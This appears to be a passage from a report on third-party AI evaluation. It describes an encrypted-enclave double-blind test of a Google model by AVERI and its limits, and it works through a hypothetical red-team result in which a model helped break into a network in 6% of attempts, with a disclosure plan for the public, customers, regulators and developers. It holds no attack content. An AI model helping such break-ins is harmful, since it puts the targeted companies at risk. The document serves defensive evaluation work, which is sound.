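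1. Google and AVERI each submitted the code they wanted to run. Either could hide parts that contained trade secrets. The design called for software to check that the hidden parts used only approved operations, none of which could send data over the network.
2. Each side approved the other's code, and they settled in advance who would receive the results.
3. A Google Cloud machine set up an enclave, a protected environment that keeps data encrypted in memory. The machine produced a signed record of the code it was running, so each side could check that it matched what they had approved.
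4. The model and the questions entered the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answered the questions there.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method but no safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private questions.

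According to MINT Research, the pilot fell short of the design in some ways. Google couldn't practically run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect or restrict. Google's own services signed and verified the record of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the operating system Google used. The model fitted on one chip, and the partners still have to show that the method works for larger models that need many chips.

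Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. The legal agreements and code reviews cost more. The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used a few public questions and GPT-2, an old public model.

The enclave protected secrets during the test, but the partners still had to decide who should see the result. They could have agreed to publish a score without revealing the questions or the weights. AVERI's test may have been too small to produce a reliable score, but partners in a larger test would also have to decide whether to publish one. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

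Similar hardware might also help customers check a published result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a system for this in *Attestable Audits* and have built a prototype. It would let users verify that they are using a model that meets a standard, while keeping the test data private. A hospital could then check that its supplier hadn't switched models after the audit, but it would still have to decide whether the audit tested the right things.

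### One red-team result and four audiences

Suppose a third-party evaluator tests whether a model will help someone break into a company's network. The model is already on the market and runs on the developer's servers. The evaluator's red team makes 200 attempts and succeeds in 12, or 6%. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3.5% to 10.2%.

An attacker who fails can try again. At a 6% success rate, someone who makes 20 similar attempts has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (51% at the low end of the interval and 88% at the high end). The interval doesn't cover differences in skill between attackers and the red team, which could make the success rate higher or lower.

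Before testing begins, the evaluator announces which model it will test and for what kind of harm. It promises to publish a result 45 days after testing ends, whatever it finds. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows the same period before disclosing software flaws. Because the date is fixed, outsiders can't infer from the evaluator's silence in the meantime that it found a weakness.

| Audience | Before a fix | After a fix | If there is no fix by day 45 |
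|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The planned test and the publication date | On day 45, the original and retested success rates with their intervals, the general method and the developer's response | The 6% rate with its interval, a warning that the weakness remains and the developer's explanation |
| Customers | In confidence, the 6% rate and ways to reduce the risk | Notice of the fix and anything they need to change, followed by the public report | The public report and updated advice |
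| The regulator | The full report, including the working attacks | Full details of the fix and the retest | Full details of the developer's response and the evaluator's objections |
| Other developers | In confidence, enough detail to test their own models | More details of the attack, once every affected developer has had time to fix it | The public report and any further detail they need to protect their models |

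The developer gets everything immediately, including the 12 successful attacks. The regulator gets the same evidence and, if it has the legal power, can order the developer to restrict the model. The regulator's role is especially important here because most victims of a break-in wouldn't be the developer's customers.

Customers get less detail because secrets are hard to keep among many people. If the developer warns 1,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the warning, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The warning should help customers protect themselves without showing anyone how to attack the model. It might advise them to turn off the model's access to certain tools. Customers that only use a chatbot may not be able to do much until the developer fixes the model.

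Other developers need to know how the attack works to test their own models, but they don't need to know how often it worked on a competitor's. The evaluator could leave out the success rate and the name of the model, although rivals might guess the name from the announcement. Each extra recipient makes a leak of the attack more likely, so the evaluator should first tell the developers whose models are most likely to have the same weakness.

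When the developer says it has fixed the problem, the evaluator should try new variations of the attack as well as the original 12. If 200 new attempts all fail, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate still extends to about 1.9%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have nearly a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The public report should therefore say that the red team's 200 new attempts all failed, without claiming that the weakness has been eliminated.

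If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes the success rate but keeps the attack private. This puts pressure on the developer without giving attackers instructions, though some will know that the model is worth attacking. The evaluator could allow a short extension if the fix is nearly ready, but it should announce the extension publicly. It should also publish early if attackers are already exploiting the weakness and a warning would help people defend themselves.

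When a weakness has no known fix, the developer can still limit who uses the model or remove the feature that makes the attack dangerous, and the evaluator can report how well these measures work. For an open-weight model, the attack may have to stay private much longer, but that doesn't justify keeping the 6% rate secret too.

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers already divide details among similar audiences, but they don't require publication after a deadline. In this arrangement, the contract has to give the evaluator a right to publish on day 45. If the contract had an exit clause, the developer could reduce the public report to the test's purpose and dates. The contract also has to guarantee access for a retest, because otherwise the developer could announce a fix that nobody outside the company had checked.
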